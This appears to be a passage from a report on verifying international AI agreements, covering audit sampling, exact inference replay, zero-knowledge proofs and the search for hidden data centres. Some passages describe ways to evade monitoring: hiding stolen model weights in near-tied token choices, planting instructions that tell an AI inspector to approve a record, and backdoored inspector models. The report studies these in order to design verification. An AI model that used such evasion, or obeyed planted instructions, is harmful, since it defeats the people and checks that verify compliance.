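*A system overview* estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. The room can repeat only a tiny fraction of them, but a small random sample is enough to detect common violations.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records contain a violation. One random check misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

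detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this gives 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 95%. If 3,000 checks find no violations, the Verifier can rule out a violation rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

| Checks, all clean | Violation rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of detecting a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 26% |
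| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so the same 3,000 checks work for a million requests or 17 billion, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country. "95% confidence" means that if the violation rate were 0.1% or higher, the checks would have at most a 5% chance of finding no violations. It doesn't mean the Prover is 95% likely to be honest.

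### What a random sample misses

At 17 billion requests a day, a violation rate of 0.1% means 17 million forbidden requests. A Prover using M to help design a weapon might need only 1,000 a day. By checking 3,000 requests a day, the Verifier would then have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of them in a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one on a given day, it would have to check about 51 million requests that day.

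Random sampling is therefore good at catching mass deployment of an untested model but poor at catching a small project with serious consequences. The Verifier is more likely to find such a project if other evidence, such as a whistleblower's tip, suggests which records to open.

The formula also counts records, which differ in size. If one hash can cover a short chat or an enormous job, the Prover can put its forbidden work into a few enormous jobs. A commenter on the draft of *A system overview* worried that the Prover would have too much control over how its work maps onto hashes. Choosing records in proportion to the computing they used would help, if the Verifier could measure that computing.

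Finally, the Verifier may miss a violation even when it checks the right record. If it recognises only half of the violations it checks, it needs about 6,000 checks to get the same 95%.

### Why the same computation can give different answers

An honest Prover could still fail a naive comparison, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant figures rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

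AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the *batch* (the group of requests the chip is handling at the same time). The resulting differences are tiny, but a language model chooses each token by comparing scores. If the two best tokens are almost tied, one run may produce "contract" where another produces "agreement", and everything after that word can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different outputs.

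The paper's own method avoids most of the problem by keeping the two runs from diverging. The checker feeds the Prover's complete answer into the model and determines which token the model would have chosen next at each position. This is also several times faster than generating the answer again, because the chips can process all the positions at once.

Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the checker also needs the *seed*, the number from which the software generated its random choices. For each token *i*, the software adds a random amount *g<sub>i</sub>*, scaled by a setting called the temperature, *T*, to the model's score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*:

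*z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*

The token with the highest *z* wins. If the checker's winner is *a* and the Prover's record has *b*, the suspicion score for that position is *z<sub>a</sub>* − *z<sub>b</sub>*. The score is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens won, and large if the model was very unlikely to choose *b*.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. One test was an undeclared switch to 4-bit weights, which make a model cheaper to run but slightly worse. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens separated the altered model from the honest one almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method couldn't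 reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when it had to allow for several kinds of chip, but it could when the checker used the same setup as the Prover.

Replacing M with a different model should be much easier to detect than a change of precision, because far more tokens would differ. Approximate matching may therefore be good enough for the deployment rule. It works less well against a Prover that uses the permitted differences to send messages.

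### Leaks inside the permitted differences

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls an AI server and hides the model's weights in the wording of the model's responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut the amount of information an attacker could hide by more than 99.5%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-alarm rate of below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the main text, a large difference for a system that examines millions of tokens.

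False alarms were a serious weakness of the 2025 detector. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested it with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token the detector classed as dangerous. They chose this rule themselves because Rinberg's team had not specified how to combine results over time. The rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest series of 250 answers, and it never caught the simpler of two attacks.

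The replacement works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a little on each answer, at odds that are no better than fair if the server is honest. At such odds, the money has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 units, however many answers are checked, so the monitor raises an alarm if it does. After allowing for errors in setting the odds, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the traffic stays similar to the honest traffic used to set them.

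This monitor caught the simpler attack on all four models tested, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The stronger attacker knew the seed and changed a token only where two candidates were nearly tied. The monitor always caught this attacker on Qwen3-32B when it hid 0.026 bits per token, but never caught it within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B when it hid 0.030 bits per token.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that such low rates may slow the theft of a whole model enough, but not the theft of small secrets. For a national data centre, even the claim about whole models is doubtful. At 0.03 bits per token, a busy site with 200,000 chips could still send out a one-terabyte model in about eight days. A longer test might catch the attack in time, but permitting no differences at all would be better.

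### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) aims to let a checker reproduce AI inference bit for bit without reducing performance. Rounding differences that look random mostly come from the order of additions, which is fixed but unknown to the checker. If the Prover records the right settings, the checker can add the numbers in the same order and get exactly the same bits.

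Cankaya ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models repeatedly on ordinary inference software. With the setup held fixed, he got identical results except with certain compressed weights, where the software let chips add numbers in whatever order they arrived. Qwen3 8B's results, for example, became exactly repeatable when he used a different routine to read its compressed weights.

The Prover has to record five things:

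- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divides the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it takes up one number per step.

The checker doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For one block of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared. He tested most blocks separately, but also ran the complete model with the A100 settings. The main failure came from an unpublished NVIDIA routine that the H100 sometimes uses for short texts.

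Imitation is slow, but checking only a sample of requests keeps the number of processors small. Without imitation, checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, each running at 60% of its peak speed. Cankaya expects imitation to multiply this by at least ten, bringing the total to a few dozen.

Exact matching would prevent the Prover from hiding messages in word choices, provided it can't pick the seed. If it could try many seeds and keep the one whose answer contained its message, the replay would still match. To prevent this, the two sides could generate seeds jointly, as they do for the random numbers in packet headers.

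Cankaya also hopes that exact replay would expose secret requests run in the same batch as declared ones, because a larger batch usually changes the rounding. This is less certain, since in his own tests batch size did not affect how the models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's, is also designed to give the same result at any batch size, so the states might have to require software whose results vary with batch size.

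### Why training is harder

A checker can repeat any single request to a finished model because each request is independent of the others. Training is harder to check because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. To repeat step 50,000, the checker needs the weights from step 49,999, but the Prover saves a full copy only occasionally.

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the Prover saves the weights every 1,000 steps. The checker can then choose among 100 segments, and repeating one takes 1% of the computing for the entire run. It can't do 3,000 small checks, because each check must cover a full segment. Saving the weights more often would allow smaller checks but require more storage.

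Training software also uses more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer alternatives because these make training more stable and easier to reproduce. But his experiments covered only inference, so exact replay of a large training run is still unproven.

If the Prover trains one model across several data centres, the checks must also cover the huge flow of data between them. In the discussion of *A system overview*, Cankaya suggested sampling those links at random. He would start by checking inference, and audit finished models until training checks are ready. Such an audit can test what a model does, but it can't establish how much computing or which data went into it.

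### Would exact replay burden everyone?

A critic in the same discussion argued that the draft made re-execution sound far too easy. Every library, compiler, custom routine and data pipeline would have to be exactly repeatable, and one exception would break the match. Some of the code belongs to vendors who won't publish it, and any update could make results unrepeatable again. These failures would affect honest and forbidden work equally, so developers would have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

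Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference. The common software packages produce them under fixed conditions, and DeepSeek has made its inference code fully repeatable for its own reasons. The Prover would have to disclose the order of additions, which would reveal very little about its methods.

The critic accepted the point for inference but not for training, and the published tests support that distinction. They also suggest that the burden on the Prover depends on what the rule requires. Recording the settings takes almost no extra work. Forcing the same result at every batch size slowed one earlier system by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown. The room would need a working copy of every software version the Prover had used, because the version affects the computation. When Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's software, the model's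 internal values differed by 1% to 5%.

### Proofs instead of a room

Cryptography might make the room unnecessary. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Prover would use one to show that it knows a set of weights matching M's commitment, and that running them on the recorded request gives the recorded answer. The Verifier's equipment would never receive the weights or the text.

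The Prover first writes the whole computation as equations between whole numbers, in an arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Much of the work then consists of proving that enormous sums are correct. One standard method, *sumcheck*, does this without the Verifier adding anything up. A very small case has four terms:

*f*(0,0) + *f*(0,1) + *f*(1,0) + *f*(1,1) = *v*

The Prover sends a formula *g*(*X*) and claims that it equals *f*(*X*,0) + *f*(*X*,1). The Verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*, then picks a random number *r* and asks the Prover to justify the smaller claim:

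*f*(*r*,0) + *f*(*r*,1) = *g*(*r*)

If *v* was false, *g* must differ from the true formula, and two different formulas of this simple kind agree at only a few points. A random *r* from a large enough range will almost certainly miss those points, so the Prover must then prove another false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. At the end, the Verifier checks one value of *f* against a commitment. Other techniques hide the numbers the two sides exchange.

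Producing such a proof takes far longer than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the Prover has to account for every intermediate value, and that the arithmetic suits AI chips badly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes both his own and FlashProve, from Anthropic:

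| System | Model | Tokens covered per second, on one chip | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.6 (A100) | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 (RTX PRO 6000) | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | 111 (H100) | Yes |

At zkLLM's speed, a daily audit of 3,000 passages would have needed 28 chips running full time, while one chip at FlashProve's speed could cover 3,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours. The comparison is rough because the chips and models differ, but the computing required no longer rules out proofs for a sampled audit.

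By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the passage. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser test. Sable proves the complete answer, including the random choices, and takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. At 3,000 proofs a day, that would take about a week.

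Both systems also prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, while today's services run on rounded decimals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely next token only 86% of the time. A proof about one version can't confirm an answer from the other, so the Prover would have to serve the whole-number version to its users. On two newer Qwen models, using whole numbers lowered scores by less than two points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Nobody has yet built Cankaya's exact imitation of chip rounding into a proof.

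A faster kind of proof reveals only part of the computation. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a record of every step of a 7-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce its full proof. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, so a Prover with a secret model could allow only a limited number of checks.

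Proof methods for training are again much less developed. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies how well the finished model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor instead of proving the training steps, so it has the same limitation as any audit of a finished model.

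For inference, the room is still the safer plan for a first agreement, because it works with the models companies already serve. But proofs are improving fast enough that the states should design the records to work with either method.

### AI inspectors

Re-execution can show that M wrote an answer, but not whether the answer was part of a covert propaganda campaign, because the replay matches regardless of what M was used for. *A system overview* treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect.

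Somebody has to read the text and judge its purpose, and a human reader would learn the secrets. The proposal is to use an AI model in the room as the inspector and let only its verdict out. *A system overview* describes three early examples:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude that reads measurements such as power and memory use, and judges whether chips were training a model or running one.
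- Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses on its own customers' conversations, gives staff only broad summaries. Anthropic deliberately doesn't connect it to automatic penalties.
- In a scheme called Agentic Witnessing, the inspector reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

A Prover could try to manipulate the inspector model by planting instructions in the text, such as a sentence telling it to approve the record. Both sides would also have to accept the model, which might contain a hidden trigger.

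An inspector will make mistakes even if nobody manipulates it, and those mistakes undermine the sampling rule. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant records. If 0.1% of records are violations, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. The inspector will flag nearly all of them, along with about 30 compliant records, so roughly nine in ten flags will be false.

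An honest Prover would also get about 30 alarms a day. The Verifier would almost never see a sample without alarms, and three extra would be within the normal daily variation. The Verifier would need to check more than 100,000 records to detect the increase reliably from the count alone.

The critic of exact replay also argued that the inspector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever runs it. If a second, slower inspection of the 33 flagged records cleared 99% of the innocent ones, the Verifier would see a false alarm only about once every three days. But the same texts may well confuse both AI inspectors, and then the second would clear far fewer.

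For now, inspectors are better suited to choosing which records to examine more closely than to deciding that a state has broken an agreement. Checking whether an approved model produced an answer provides a much firmer basis for an accusation.

### When the recorder itself may be flawed

All these calculations are valid only if the hashes match the data that crossed the tap. If the Prover has defeated the recorder, the Verifier will sample from a false set of records, and every check will pass.

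Let *f* be the probability that a secret flaw defeats the recorder entirely. The chance of detecting a violation is then:

detection = (1 − *f*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If *f* is 10%, the 95% from 3,000 checks falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. With 10,000 checks it rises to almost 90%, and more checks cannot raise it above 90%.

Suppose the Verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the Prover is cheating on 0.1% of records. With a perfect recorder, 3,000 clean checks reduce that suspicion to 1.2%. If the recorder has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of detecting the cheating falls only from 95% to 86%, but the suspicion left after the same clean checks is 3.5%, nearly three times as high. Even unlimited sampling would leave it at 2.4%.

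After a few thousand checks, the Verifier gains more from testing the recorder than from opening more records. Adding a second recorder with a different design would help most. If each recorder had an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, there would be only a 1% chance that both were flawed, and the limit on the Verifier's confidence would rise from 90% to 99%.

Nobody can measure *f* for a real device, for the same reasons that it is hard to interpret a security test that finds no flaws. The calculation may also make the recorder look better than it is, because it assumes that flaws and cheating are unrelated. A covert adversary has good reason to comply unless it has found a flaw, in which case it can cheat with little risk. The states most likely to cheat would therefore be those whose records always pass the check.

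## Finding undeclared facilities and judging ambiguous evidence

Even a perfect recorder covers only the site where it is installed. Suppose the Prover declares ten data centres and passes every check at them. Those results would be the same if it were running N, the untested model, in an eleventh building, so the Verifier learns almost nothing from them about whether the eleventh exists. At most, the Verifier might notice that the Prover had released a model more capable than its declared computing could have produced.

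The Verifier therefore needs to find traces that a hidden site would leave, such as missing chips, waste heat, electricity use or the knowledge of people who work there. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found more focus on controlling chips already monitored than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these measures to fail as violations require less computing.

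The table combines their estimates with ways of evading detection listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). An H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip from 2022, and researchers often measure other chips in *H100-equivalents*.

| Means of search | What it can reveal | Scale | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips that never reached a declared site | Any number in principle | Smuggling, old stock, home-made chips |
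| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | Reliable above about 10,000 H100s | Building underground, sending heat into water |
| Power records | Large loads that run day and night | About 10,000 H100s, with many false leads | Putting the site inside a power plant |
| Customs and financial records | Unusual purchases | Depends on the size of the purchase | Shell companies |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What a building is for | No fixed minimum, but small sites have few staff | Small, loyal teams |
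| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Secret | Counter-intelligence and false information |

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over looking for secret buildings. The buildings can be hard to spot, and a state may be able to link many small sites into one training run, but very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

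In principle, the Verifier adds up all the chips ever made and subtracts those declared or destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

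A violation might need only 5,000 chips, or about one in every 4,000 worldwide. Accounting for 99% of all chips would still leave 200,000 missing, enough for 40 such violations. Governments could do better than outside researchers, because they can demand sales records from manufacturers and send inspectors to count the chips customers received.

Smuggling shows how inaccurate such records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. In one unproven case, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA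 could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

An agreement might work better than export controls, because China has no duty to enforce those controls and selling the restricted chips is legal there. But the first inventory is the hardest part of chip tracking, because a state could leave chips it has already obtained in secret out of its first declaration. If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would slowly shrink as chips wore out.

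China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC's records. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex.

### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which has to be removed. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. It could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual from above. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips would resemble that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

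The 10-megawatt limit for satellites comes from a single image-recognition program, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The analysis assumes nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

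A site near this limit, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in four months. Four proposals in the survey set a fixed ceiling on training, and two of them would forbid a run of that size. One of those two would also require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s, but satellites could not find groups that small.

According to Scher and Thiergart, another weakness of satellite images is that they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts, but could hardly visit every one above 0.1 megawatts.

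Infrared images can help find data centres, which stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. Wasil and colleagues consider this promising but note that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water. Ten megawatts of heat would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second by about 0.02°C. Building underground hides the site itself, but intelligence agencies already have ways to detect tunnelling.

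Power records also show this steady load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines run around the clock too. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some using up to 500 megawatts. The records belong to the Prover's power companies, so the Verifier would have to obtain them by agreement or espionage. A site inside a power plant might not appear in the grid's records.

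The Prover might not need a building on its own territory, because it could rent chips in a third country, perhaps through a front company. Ownership of a data centre is often public, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the rental arrangements are sometimes secret. Two states verifying an agreement would therefore need help from the other countries that host large numbers of AI chips.

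### People who know

Somebody has to build a hidden data centre, wire it and keep it running. Suppose that each person who knows its purpose has an independent 1% chance each year of telling the Verifier. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks within a year is:

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%

The figure is 18% if only 20 people know. A state can lower it further by choosing loyal staff, watching them and telling most of them a cover story. AI agents may also do more of the work engineers do now, leaving fewer people with anything to report.

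Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Money is less useful to someone who can't leave the country or whose family would suffer for the report. Paying for reports also attracts false ones, and a state could send a fake whistleblower to waste the inspectors' time or damage their credibility.

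Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews as a way to reach staff who can't safely contact the Verifier. If inspectors speak privately to everyone in a given job, no one attracts suspicion by attending. The inspectors can also compare accounts. A team of electricians might disagree about where they spent the spring, or a senior AI researcher might be unable to describe any recent work. But well-prepared accomplices can agree on a story, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology.

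Nobody has measured how often these methods would expose a secret AI project. Crypto AG kept its secret for decades, partly because so few people knew it. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, an event a Verifier could hardly plan for.

### Evidence that an agency can't show

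Intelligence agencies may know more about a rival's hidden sites than anyone else. They can combine satellite images with intercepted messages, stolen records and human sources, and they don't need the rival's permission. Some past agreements have depended on such intelligence. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered large warships, which states could monitor through espionage.

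The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing abroad. Human sources may become more important to that work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood agencies with noise and disinformation.

Using what the agencies learn is harder. Suppose an American agency has a source inside a hidden Chinese data centre. If the United States publishes a floor plan, China can work out who had access to it. If it publishes only its conclusion, China can deny it, and a neutral body has no way to tell a true claim from a mistake or a lie. The United States might reasonably decide to say nothing to protect the source, which would leave the violation unpunished.

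A partial solution is to use secret evidence to choose where to look, and evidence that everyone can check to decide what happened. The agency gives inspectors an address, and the finding is based on what they see when they visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images in this way to plan inspections. To protect the source, inspectors could mix the suspicious address with others picked at random. The approach works only if the agreement allows visits to undeclared sites and inspectors arrive before the Prover can clear the building.

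### Confident and wrong about Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no such weapons. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The agencies had reasons to be suspicious. They had failed to see how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced before the Gulf War, and Iraq had deceived inspectors afterwards. But Coe and Vaynman report that the 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them or change their minds.

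This reasoning isn't foolish, but it makes a belief very hard to correct. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that a programme exists, and thinks a search would miss it 90% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the analyst should still be 78% sure:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

If the search would miss a real programme only 20% of the time, the same empty result should lower the figure to 44%. A Verifier that believed its rival could hide 100,000 chips inside a mountain would be in the first analyst's position, and no number of empty searches of the same kind would reassure it much. It would help to measure how good the search is, which a state could do by asking its analysts to find data centres of known size that it or its allies had disguised.

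Secrecy made the error harder to find. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence controlled access to him, so American analysts relied mostly on reports of what he had said. Other governments and the public were even less able to judge his credibility.

Iraq's behaviour also misled people. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow the government, not because it still had weapons to hide. To outsiders, the two motives looked alike. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. The Verifier could then respond to a refused inspection without having to claim to know what inspectors would have found.

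### Layers that fail together

The usual way to deal with imperfect evidence is to collect several kinds. If three layers of detection each miss half of all violations, and they fail independently, together they miss only 12.5%. But a spy in the office that coordinates the Verifier's inspections, informants and satellites could make all three fail together, by giving the Prover the inspection schedule, the informants' names and the times when satellites will be overhead. The Prover could then hide every violation from all three.

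If there is a 20% chance of such a penetration, the overall chance of escape is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%

Adding a fourth layer run from the same office would reduce this to 25%. Halving the chance of the penetration would reduce it to about 21%, so the Verifier would gain more from keeping its layers separate. Different agencies, or different countries, could run them without sharing staff or computers, but they would find it harder to combine their clues.

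Layers can also fail together without any spy, because a small site is hard to find by almost every method. It gives off less heat, uses less electricity and employs fewer people. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of large sites and 90% of small ones, and that half of the hidden sites are small. Each layer then misses half of all sites on average. If the layers' misses are independent among sites of the same size, all three miss 0.1% of the large sites and 73% of the small ones, or about 36% overall. That is nearly three times the 12.5% they would miss if their misses were independent across all sites. A Prover that understood this would build only small sites, and all three layers would miss 73% of them on average.

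Chip tracking is valuable here because it doesn't depend on the size of the building. A thousand missing chips leave the same gap in the accounts whether they are in one hall or ten containers. Chip tracking has weaknesses, especially with chip stocks from before the agreement, but they differ from those of satellites and power records.

Several sources can also repeat the same mistake. If three agencies accuse a state but all relied on the same defector, the Verifier has only one piece of evidence. Agencies that keep their sources secret even from allies may not notice the overlap.

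### Fault or cheating?

A verification system that makes a million checks a year, with one false alarm in every 10,000, will produce:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 alarms

A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week. If the Prover also commits one real violation and the system catches it, only one of that year's 101 alarms is genuine. A government can't ignore every alarm without giving up verification, but it would soon wreck the agreement if it treated each one as an accusation.

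The pattern of alarms is some help in interpreting them. If the 100 alarms came from 50 similar sites, each would have two a year on average. By chance alone, at least one site would have ten or more alarms in a year only about once every 430 years. Ten alarms at one site in a year would therefore deserve attention, but a badly made sensor could cause them as easily as cheating could. Technicians could replace the sensor with one from another supplier. If the alarms continued, the original sensor was probably not at fault. If they stopped, the sensor might have been at fault, or the Prover might have paused its cheating while the technicians were there.

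A third state, or a Verifier that wants an excuse to leave the agreement, may also deliberately cause an alarm. So the investigators have to establish whether a discrepancy is real and who caused it.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A jointly run technical office would receive the records, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two states would settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. An escalation procedure built on these ideas might have five steps:

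1. Both sides seal the device and preserve its records, so that neither can tamper with the evidence.
2. Within two days, technicians from both sides repeat the check on different equipment. Most faults should end here, and the joint office keeps a log of them.
3. If the discrepancy remains, the Prover has a fixed time to explain it and open more records.
4. If the explanation fails, inspectors visit under agreed limits on where they can go and what they can see.
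5. If the Prover refuses access or misses a deadline, it has broken the agreement, whatever the original cause of the alarm.

The deadlines have to match how fast a violation could happen. The training run that took 10,000 chips four months would take 200,000 similar chips about six days. A month-long procedure would be too slow for a large site unless the Prover had to stop the disputed work in the meantime. But if every alarm stopped work, an honest Prover would lose a lot of money, and a hostile Verifier would have a reason to cause false alarms.

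The consequences should also come in steps, such as adding inspections, then closing one site, and only then ending the agreement. If the only penalty is to end the agreement, a government that values it will be tempted to explain away all but the worst evidence.

### Three inspections or seven

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more violations. They can calculate this tradeoff, but not how much doubt a state should accept.

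The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year. The United States had reduced its demand to ten and then seven, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time, and would go no lower.

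Suppose there were 100 doubtful tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 3% chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. If better seismometers narrowed the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 30% and 70%. The value of an inspection therefore depended heavily on the quality of the seismology. Some critics argued that seismology had improved so much that Washington no longer needed to insist on inspections.

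But even an exact figure would not have settled the argument. By the rule for covert adversaries, a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would lose 50 units if caught and gain 10 from cheating, but not one that would gain 20. Seismometers can't measure how much Moscow would value a secret test or fear being caught, so somebody has to judge both.

American officials disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspections.

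In an AI agreement, the equivalent dispute might be over how many undeclared buildings inspectors could visit each year. Better satellites and chip records would make each visit more useful, but the two governments would still have to choose a number, and opponents at home could always argue that it was too low.

### When access exposes too much

The Soviet Union had a reason to resist inspections even if it intended to comply, because inspectors can be spies. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to be sure that a rival is complying, but the same access may show it how to defeat that rival.

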